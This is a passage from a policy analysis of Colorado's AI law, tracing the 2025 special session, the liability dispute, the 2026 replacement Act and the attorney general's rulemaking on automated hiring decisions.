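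The Governor's Office of Information Technology also asked for amendments, and a later committee amendment was based on the assumption that the office would need eight more staff and about $1.8 million. The bankers' neutral position probably reflected bargaining, since the committee exempted routine account transactions and many bank anti-fraud systems that day. The committee then approved the bill 4 to 3.

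### The deal of August 24

By Sunday, August 24, Rodriguez believed he had a deal. Wilson's *Colorado special session leads to further delay of state's AI law* outlines its terms, which included simpler disclosures, a right for people to correct information about themselves, and a new division of liability between developers and deployers.

Under the amendments adopted that day, the disclosure duties would have started in May 2026 instead of February. Rodriguez also dropped a requirement to tell a rejected person which 20 personal characteristics had most influenced the decision. The Consumer Technology Association had called that requirement potentially unworkable. Instead, people could have asked within 90 days for a description of the most influential characteristics and where they came from.

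The trouble was an amendment making developers "jointly and severally" liable with deployers. Its text, in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Journal* (2025), applied whenever a deployer's use of an AI system had helped cause a violation of law for which the deployer was liable. The developer would have shared that liability if three conditions held:

- the deployer had used the system for its intended or advertised purpose;
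- the developer had intended or could reasonably have anticipated the way the deployer used it;
- the deployer had not materially altered the output with data of its own that involved independent judgment.

The Senate adopted the amendment on Sunday, then reversed it 35 to 0 the same day on Rodriguez's own motion. Simon, in *Colorado's AI Act*, writes that the bill already contained joint and several liability, softened by safe harbors (conditions that protect a company from liability), and that the amendment removed the safe harbors. If so, the reversal only restored a milder version of a rule that developers disliked. The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law* instead describes the amendment as creating the liability. In either case, the deal was falling apart by Monday morning.

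### How joint and several liability works

Suppose Maria, the rejected applicant, wins $100,000 from the Denver employer under employment discrimination law. The court finds the employer 70% at fault and the maker of the scoring software 30%. If the law divides liability by fault, each company owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, Maria can collect the full $100,000 from either one. A company that pays more than its share can then claim the excess from the other under what lawyers call a right of contribution. Rodriguez's amendment included this right and required courts to set the percentages.

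| Who can pay | Divided by fault | Joint and several |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies | Employer $70,000, developer $30,000 | The same, after contribution |
| Only the developer | Developer $30,000; Maria loses $70,000 | Developer $100,000 |
| Only the employer | Employer $70,000; Maria loses $30,000 | Employer $100,000 |

The two rules lead to different final outcomes only when one of the liable companies cannot pay. One rule then leaves the victim with the loss, while the other makes the remaining company cover it. A large software company would face the most risk under the second rule, because it can always pay and some of its thousands of customers will go bankrupt. It might also have to pay first and then try to recover the money from its customer.

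Employers had less reason than developers to object. The amendment let an employer that would otherwise have been liable for all the damages share them with the developer. An employer that bought software from a failing startup could still owe more than it would if damages were divided by fault. The Colorado Chamber's warning of "higher legal risks for all businesses" was therefore right for developers but doubtful for many deployers, unless vendors responded by raising prices or leaving the state.

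### Who broke the deal

Rodriguez blamed the technology industry, telling the Senate that business, consumer advocates, labor and educators had come together, but "big tech didn't like the bill because they don't like the liability" (The Colorado Sun, 2025). Titone said large technology companies had refused to compromise or accept any liability, and she took her name off the bill when it became a simple delay.

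The Colorado Chamber of Commerce gave a different account in its *Colorado Chamber Statement on AI Legislation*, saying that it and CTA had "worked in good faith to find a compromise" but that "certain groups" wanted a liability system no other state had. In its own statement, CTA welcomed the delay and did not mention liability.

The two sides agreed that liability ended the talks but disagreed about whether industry had gone back on a deal or had never accepted one. *Colorado Special Session Sends First Set of Bills to Governor* (Brumer and Wilson, 2025) quotes Rodriguez as saying, "My coalition reached a deal less than 24 hours ago." His statement doesn't settle the question, because a deal within his coalition might not have included CTA.

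No business group is known to have accepted the deal. The Colorado Sun said only that "some in the tech industry" had taken part, and Rodriguez did not say whom he meant by "business". The Colorado Chamber urged legislators to vote against the liability provision. Route Fifty's *Colorado delays implementing first-in-the-nation AI law* reports that BSA thought the proposed deal "fell short". The bankers are a possible candidate because they had moved to neutral, but they did so three days before the deal, and neutrality is not acceptance. The charge that CTA broke its word is therefore unproven.

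Rodriguez had a better point when he said that the industry would rather go back to the 2024 Act. That Act put most of the paperwork on deployers and did not make developers share their customers' liability. A developer could easily have been better off keeping it for a while longer than accepting a lighter law with shared liability. The choice was much less obvious for an employer, which may be why Rodriguez distinguished "business" from "big tech".

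### The delay and the lobbying behind it

On Monday, August 25, Rodriguez replaced the entire bill with a delay of the AI law's effective date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. The House first backed October 1 but then accepted June 30. The final votes on August 26 were 48 to 14 in the House and 29 to 3 in the Senate. Nearly all the opposition came from Democrats who disliked the delay. Polis signed the bill two days later.

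The best-known figure from the session, 150 lobbyists, comes from an Axios Denver analysis of state records. Simon quotes the analysis as finding that more than 100 companies and organizations had hired roughly 150 lobbyists to shape Rodriguez's bill. Bzdek (2025), in *The big winner of the special session*, wrote that the tech industry had hired 150 lobbyists, more than the state's 100 legislators. This overstates the industry's number, because the organizations included health care companies, and FastDemocracy's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025) also lists lobbyists for the ACLU of Colorado and the Colorado AFL-CIO, which supported the bill. CTA had four entries there, apparently all from one consulting firm. Industry clearly had far more lobbyists than its opponents, but the count does not show how many more.

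Many observers saw the delay as a victory for industry. Axios headlined its report *Big Tech wins in delay of Colorado's AI transparency bill* (2025), and Bzdek called the technology industry the session's biggest winner. Oduro, who had testified for Rodriguez's bill on behalf of the research institute Data & Society, argued that companies had gained another session to weaken or repeal the law.

Simon thought the outcome was a win for the law. Every duty in the 2024 Act survived, and industry's lobbying produced no exemptions or narrower scope. Industry did get a delay of nearly five months, but Rodriguez had already been offering three. CTA had asked in May for a delay to the end of 2026, so it got less time than it wanted.

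Simon was right about what changed in August but underestimated the importance of the June 30 date. It fell after the 2026 regular session ended, so CTA and its allies had a full session to replace the Act before any company had to comply. Simon also predicted that the approaching deadline would make wholesale changes "practically impossible", but the legislature repealed and replaced the Act the following May.

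## The 2026 compromise and the dispute over its rules

In September 2025, soon after the special session, the Colorado Technology Association (CTA) and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce wrote jointly in Colorado Politics that the delay was an opportunity to build on existing progress instead of starting over. Eight months later, the legislature repealed the 2024 Act and replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189 ("the 2026 Act"). CTA and the ACLU of Colorado both testified in support of the new bill.

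### The working group

Governor Polis convened the Colorado AI Policy Work Group in a letter dated October 13, 2025. According to The Gazette's *Gov. Polis convenes new working group* (2025), it had 19 voting and two nonvoting members, and only five people returned from the 26-member task force of 2024. Polis left out lawmakers and lobbyists but included heads of groups that lobby, such as Loren Furman, president of the Colorado Chamber. CTA also took part. A year earlier, Furman had suggested hiring a professional facilitator, and this time the group had one.

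Other members included Anaya Robinson of the ACLU of Colorado, Marissa Molina of the Community Economic Defense Project, Adam Fox of the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative, and Roger Gose, a school district's technology director. Adam Burrows, a venture capitalist, and Sam Gilman, also of the Community Economic Defense Project, carried messages between the business and consumer groups. In *Artificial intelligence working group agrees on framework to replace Colorado law* (2026), Burrows told The Gazette that liability and enforcement took hundreds of hours.

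The group met in private. That probably made concessions easier than they had been on the task force, which debated in public, but it also means outsiders can't tell who gave up what. Members repeatedly put off the final vote, partly because they disagreed about whether to exempt hospitals and insurers entirely.

### What the unanimous vote meant

On March 17, 2026, Polis announced that the group had reached "unanimous agreement" on a framework. Nearly every member had also voted for "targeted revisions" (Coltrain and Klamann, *Colorado inches closer to new AI regulations*), and those revisions could conflict. Burrows was one of the few who accepted the draft as it stood, but CTA said in a statement quoted in KUNC's *AI policy group makes recommendations* (2026) that it had voted to move the framework forward based on targeted revisions. Press reports don't say which revisions it wanted.

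The vote was therefore an agreement to send a draft to the legislature. The governor's office acknowledged this and left "refinements" to the legislative process, according to MeriTalk's *Revised Colorado AI Framework Wins Governor's Support*. Robinson called the path from there "clear as mud". But the two camps now had a common text, which they had failed to produce in 2025.

The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026) describes a framework built on notices to consumers, with liability divided by fault and no new right to sue. It gave companies 90 days to cure a violation without civil penalties, although the attorney general could still ask a court to stop future violations. Senator Rodriguez, who had not been in the group, introduced the bill on May 1 with one major change, cutting the cure period to 60 days and having it expire in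 2030. Westword's *"Massive Amounts of Money" Doomed Colorado's Landmark 2024 AI Law, Says Sponsor* (2026) reports that he compared the longer version to a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

### How the sides crossed at the hearing

The Senate business committee heard the bill on May 5, eight days before the session ended. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) lists 12 witnesses in support, 10 who wanted amendments, one neutral (the facilitator), and none opposed.

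| Group | Rodriguez's bill, August 2025 | SB 26-189, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CTA | Amend | Support |
| ACLU of Colorado | Support | Support |
| Colorado Chamber of Commerce | Amend | Amend |
| TechNet | Amend | Sought changes; not on the official witness list |
| Consumer Reports | Support | Amend |
| Towards Justice | Support | Amend |
| Data & Society | Support | Amend |
| Colorado AFL-CIO | Support | Sought changes; not on the official witness list |

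CTA and the ACLU of Colorado were now on the same side, and each disagreed with some of its usual partners. Membership in the working group partly explains this. Robinson, Molina, Fox and Gose had all helped negotiate the draft and supported the bill. Fox warned legislators that changes could upset the bill's balance.

The Colorado Chamber was unusual in being friendly to the bill without formally endorsing it. Furman was in the working group and told the committee, "We found the balance", but testified under an "amend" position. Colorado Politics' *Colorado lawmakers advance rewrite of 2024 law to regulate artificial intelligence* (2026) had reported the same position the day before, along with Furman's view that the bill was probably as strong as it could be.

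The Colorado AFL-CIO and Local 7799 of the Communications Workers of America wanted to remove the right to cure. Jade Kelly, the local's president, said in The Sum & Substance's *Once-controversial AI regulatory bill gets unanimous backing in first committee* (2026) that this right took away one of workers' main protections against discrimination. That is an overstatement, because the cure period applies only to violations of the 2026 Act, and a worker can still sue under Colorado's existing discrimination law without waiting for it to end. But the unions had a good practical point, since an applicant who should have received a notice in March and gets it in July has probably lost the job, and the company may pay no penalty.

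On the other side, the American Innovators Network asked Rodriguez, without success, to let the right to cure continue past 2030. Andrew Wood of TechNet also failed to win a change under which companies would tell rejected people only the categories of information used about them, not the types and sources.

The Business Software Alliance (BSA) criticized the bill more harshly than any witness did. Its *CO AI Law Revisions Raise Significant Concerns* (2026), published the day before the hearing, said the bill would broaden the law's scope, disrupt contracts and make developers responsible for decisions outside their control. The complaint about scope is only partly right. The bill dropped the exemption for small businesses, but it also narrowed the law to outputs that affect a decision, whereas the 2024 Act covered outputs that could alter one.

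BSA's complaint about liability is stronger. The bill made developers liable only for uses they had intended, advertised or agreed to, but even in those cases a software company does not choose whom its customer hires. BSA said it would prefer a law requiring both developers and deployers to assess their systems for risk. Robert Lindgren of the AFL-CIO also objected to losing the assessments, so on this point BSA was closer to organized labor than to CTA.

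The committee approved the bill 5 to 0. It passed both chambers easily, and Polis signed it on May 14.

### The 2026 Act and the demands of December 2024

The signed text of Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* gave neither side its original proposal.

| Issue | CTA and partners, 2024 | Public interest coalition, 2024 | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Known risks only | Replace with a ban on discriminatory systems | None |
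| Impact assessments | Meeting the Act's requirements counts as reasonable care | Keep, and cover more than discrimination | None |
| Human review | Report to the attorney general instead | Keep, with fewer exceptions | Yes, "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Right to cure | 90 days | None; narrow the existing defense too | 60 days, until 2030 |
| Liability | Developers answer only for intended, contracted uses | Companies liable however careful they were | Divided by fault; developers liable only for intended or marketed uses |
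| Private lawsuits | No new right | New right to sue | No new right |
| Start date | February 1, 2027 | No delay requested | January 1, 2027 |

Businesses won more than CTA had requested on the first two rows. CTA's draft would have trimmed the duty of care, but the 2026 Act abolished it, along with the requirements to run risk management programs and report discrimination to the attorney general. The Act also excludes routine scheduling and software that only summarizes information for a human, so the résumé summaries that the 2024 Act probably covered are now mostly outside the law.

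But CTA failed to remove human review. It also wanted companies to be able to withhold anything "confidential or proprietary". The 2026 Act lets them withhold only trade secrets and legally protected information, and they must say when they do. CTA's draft would also have exempted lenders covered by federal credit law. Under the Act, a lender's federal notice can satisfy the state's notice rules for a credit decision, but the lender's hiring software is still covered.

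The coalition did not get the ban or the private right of action it wanted, and it lost the assessments in the 2024 Act. It kept the notices and the right to correct wrong data, and it got rid of the 50-employee threshold it had criticized. Companies get time to fix a violation only if the attorney general thinks a fix is possible, and the attorney general can skip that period for knowing or repeated violations.

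Exclusive enforcement by the attorney general looks weak, though, because the legislature gave the Department of Law only $46,190 for the first year, based on an estimate that it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. The appropriation supports the argument of Jed Brown, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, who had told the committee that the office could not handle the number of violations he expected and had asked lawmakers to allow private lawsuits.

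A prominent notice near the online application would be enough to tell Maria, the rejected job applicant, about the scoring software in advance. Within 30 days of rejecting her, the company would have to explain in plain language what part the software played. She could then ask for its name, version and developer, and for the types, categories and sources of data used. She could correct her employment dates, but she could not demand a change to the score itself. She could ask for a human to reconsider the decision, but the company could refuse if this was not commercially reasonable.

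Maria could not sue under the 2026 Act. If she won damages under state discrimination law, the employer and the developer would each pay according to their share of the fault. The August 2025 talks had failed over joint and several liability. The Act does not create such liability, but it leaves in place any that existing law allows.

The 2026 Act also prevents the companies from undoing this division by contract. A developer could have used an indemnity clause, in which one company promises to cover the other's legal losses, to make the employer pay the developer's share of Maria's damages. The Act voids such clauses in discrimination cases when they shift liability for a company's own conduct, unless the customer used the software in a way that a compliant developer never intended or agreed to. This rule is probably what BSA meant by disrupting contracts, and it matters most for small employers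 that have to accept a large vendor's terms.

Hospitals and insurers got most of the exemptions that had held up the working group. Health care providers and health plans covered by federal privacy law mainly have to give patients a general notice, although hospitals must give more information when they use software to decide who gets financial assistance. Insurers already subject to Colorado's insurance algorithm law count as compliant in their insurance business. Neither exemption covers hiring.

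### Reactions to the new law

Polis called the law "a model for the rest of the country". The Colorado Chamber said he had sent a signal by making it one of the first two bills he signed after the session, according to The Center Square's *Colorado governor signs AI, jobs legislation* (2026). Burrows had already called the end of the old compliance and reporting requirements a huge win for businesses and consumers.

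The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) had signed the coalition's 2024 letter. Its *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) said the new law removed important safety and testing requirements and exempted many of the industries likely to use these systems. Representative Javier Mabrey, a Denver Democrat, voted for the bill because "some regulation is better than none". Even Rodriguez told the committee he was not happy with how much narrower the bill was. He blamed the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies had spent on the issue, and said the bill also reflected the Trump administration's different approach to AI.

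### The lawsuit and federal pressure

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in April 2026 to overturn the 2024 Act. It argued that parts of the law violated the First Amendment's protection of speech and the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. The U.S. Department of Justice moved to intervene. On April 27 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement, as Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports, and Attorney General Phil Weiser agreed not to enforce the law while the dispute continued.

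The lawsuit may help explain why the bill passed so easily, but it does not explain the framework, because it came after the working group's vote. By May, labor and consumer groups could no longer count on the 2024 Act taking effect on June 30 if they rejected the compromise, so the old law was a much worse alternative for them than it had been a year earlier.

Federal pressure had started by 2025, when President Trump's executive order against state AI laws singled out Colorado. The order claimed that the state required companies to alter truthful AI outputs, but Government Technology's *Colorado AI Group Reveals Its Approved Policy Guidelines* notes that no Colorado law required this. In March 2026 the administration was also working with House Republicans on a bill to block state AI rules. The criticism continued after Colorado repealed the 2024 Act. In July, Sequeira (2026) reported in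 *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a new federal proposal still named the law.

### The attorney general's rules

The 2026 Act requires the attorney general to adopt rules by January 1, 2027 on what companies must tell people they reject and how human review works. It also lets the office clarify "materially influence", the phrase that replaced "substantial factor". The law covers a system only if its output is more than a minor factor in a decision and affects the outcome. The dispute over how much software must influence a decision to be covered has therefore moved from the legislature to Weiser's office.

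In its July comments, *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), BSA said it supported the law's "overarching goals", a softer line than in May. It wanted the rules to cover only outputs that someone relied on and that changed the decision, much as it had proposed in 2024. It also asked that makers of general-purpose AI tools not count as developers merely because a customer used the tools for hiring. It suggested following California's new regulations, which cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions. In 2024 the coalition had cited a broader California definition for the opposite purpose.

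Weiser's office filed proposed rules on August 11. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) would require companies to give the principal reasons for an adverse decision. The 2024 Act included this requirement, but the 2026 Act does not spell it out. The rules would also list factors for deciding when human review is commercially reasonable, which could determine whether people like Maria get a review.

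The office asked for comments on two tests of "materially influence" (林, 2026, *科羅拉多州將辦AI監管聽證會 聚焦就業工具與隱私保護*). Under the broader test, a factor is minor only if its effect is trivial or incidental. The software is presumed to have materially influenced the decision if its output concerned the applicant, the recruiter saw it and the decision matched it. Maria's employer could rebut this by showing, for example, that the recruiter had recorded a decision before seeing the score. Under the narrower test, the score could count as minor if other, independent factors played a "significantly larger role". The employer would have to show that a recruiter with the necessary knowledge and authority had independently reviewed substantial other information.

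The interim draft of October 6 adopted the narrower test but kept a presumption that the software mattered. Crenshaw (2026) welcomed the test but objected to the presumption in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which is separate from the Colorado Chamber. Crenshaw argued that the presumption confused correlation with causation, because a recruiter could agree with the software for independent reasons. That is true, but the employer can use its records to prove it. Without a presumption, the attorney general would have to prove what the recruiter was thinking.

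Crenshaw also objected to a rule requiring companies to name their sources of personal data, including specific data brokers and former employers. The U.S. Chamber wanted companies to disclose only categories of sources, which was close to TechNet's request in May. The Chamber also opposed giving people their final score, such as the 38 Maria would see under the interim draft, saying this could expose how a model works.

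At the October 26 public hearing, business groups from technology, banking and other industries asked for more time to comply and warned of conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. In written comments, the U.S. Chamber asked for at least 12 months after the final rules, a grace period or staged deadlines. Weiser's office had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations." Crenshaw pointed out that this promise was not binding, and Weiser's departure in January, days after the law takes effect, weakens it further. However, the 60-day cure period already protects most companies that make an honest mistake.

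EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay wanted stronger rules. They called the draft a positive step, but EPIC's Kara Williams testified that many of its provisions would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility", as EPIC reported on October 28. EPIC and the Consumer Federation had both signed the coalition's letter in 2024. No comments on the rules from CTA, the ACLU of Colorado or the Colorado AFL-CIO have surfaced, so it is unclear whether the groups that came together in May still agree on what the law should require.
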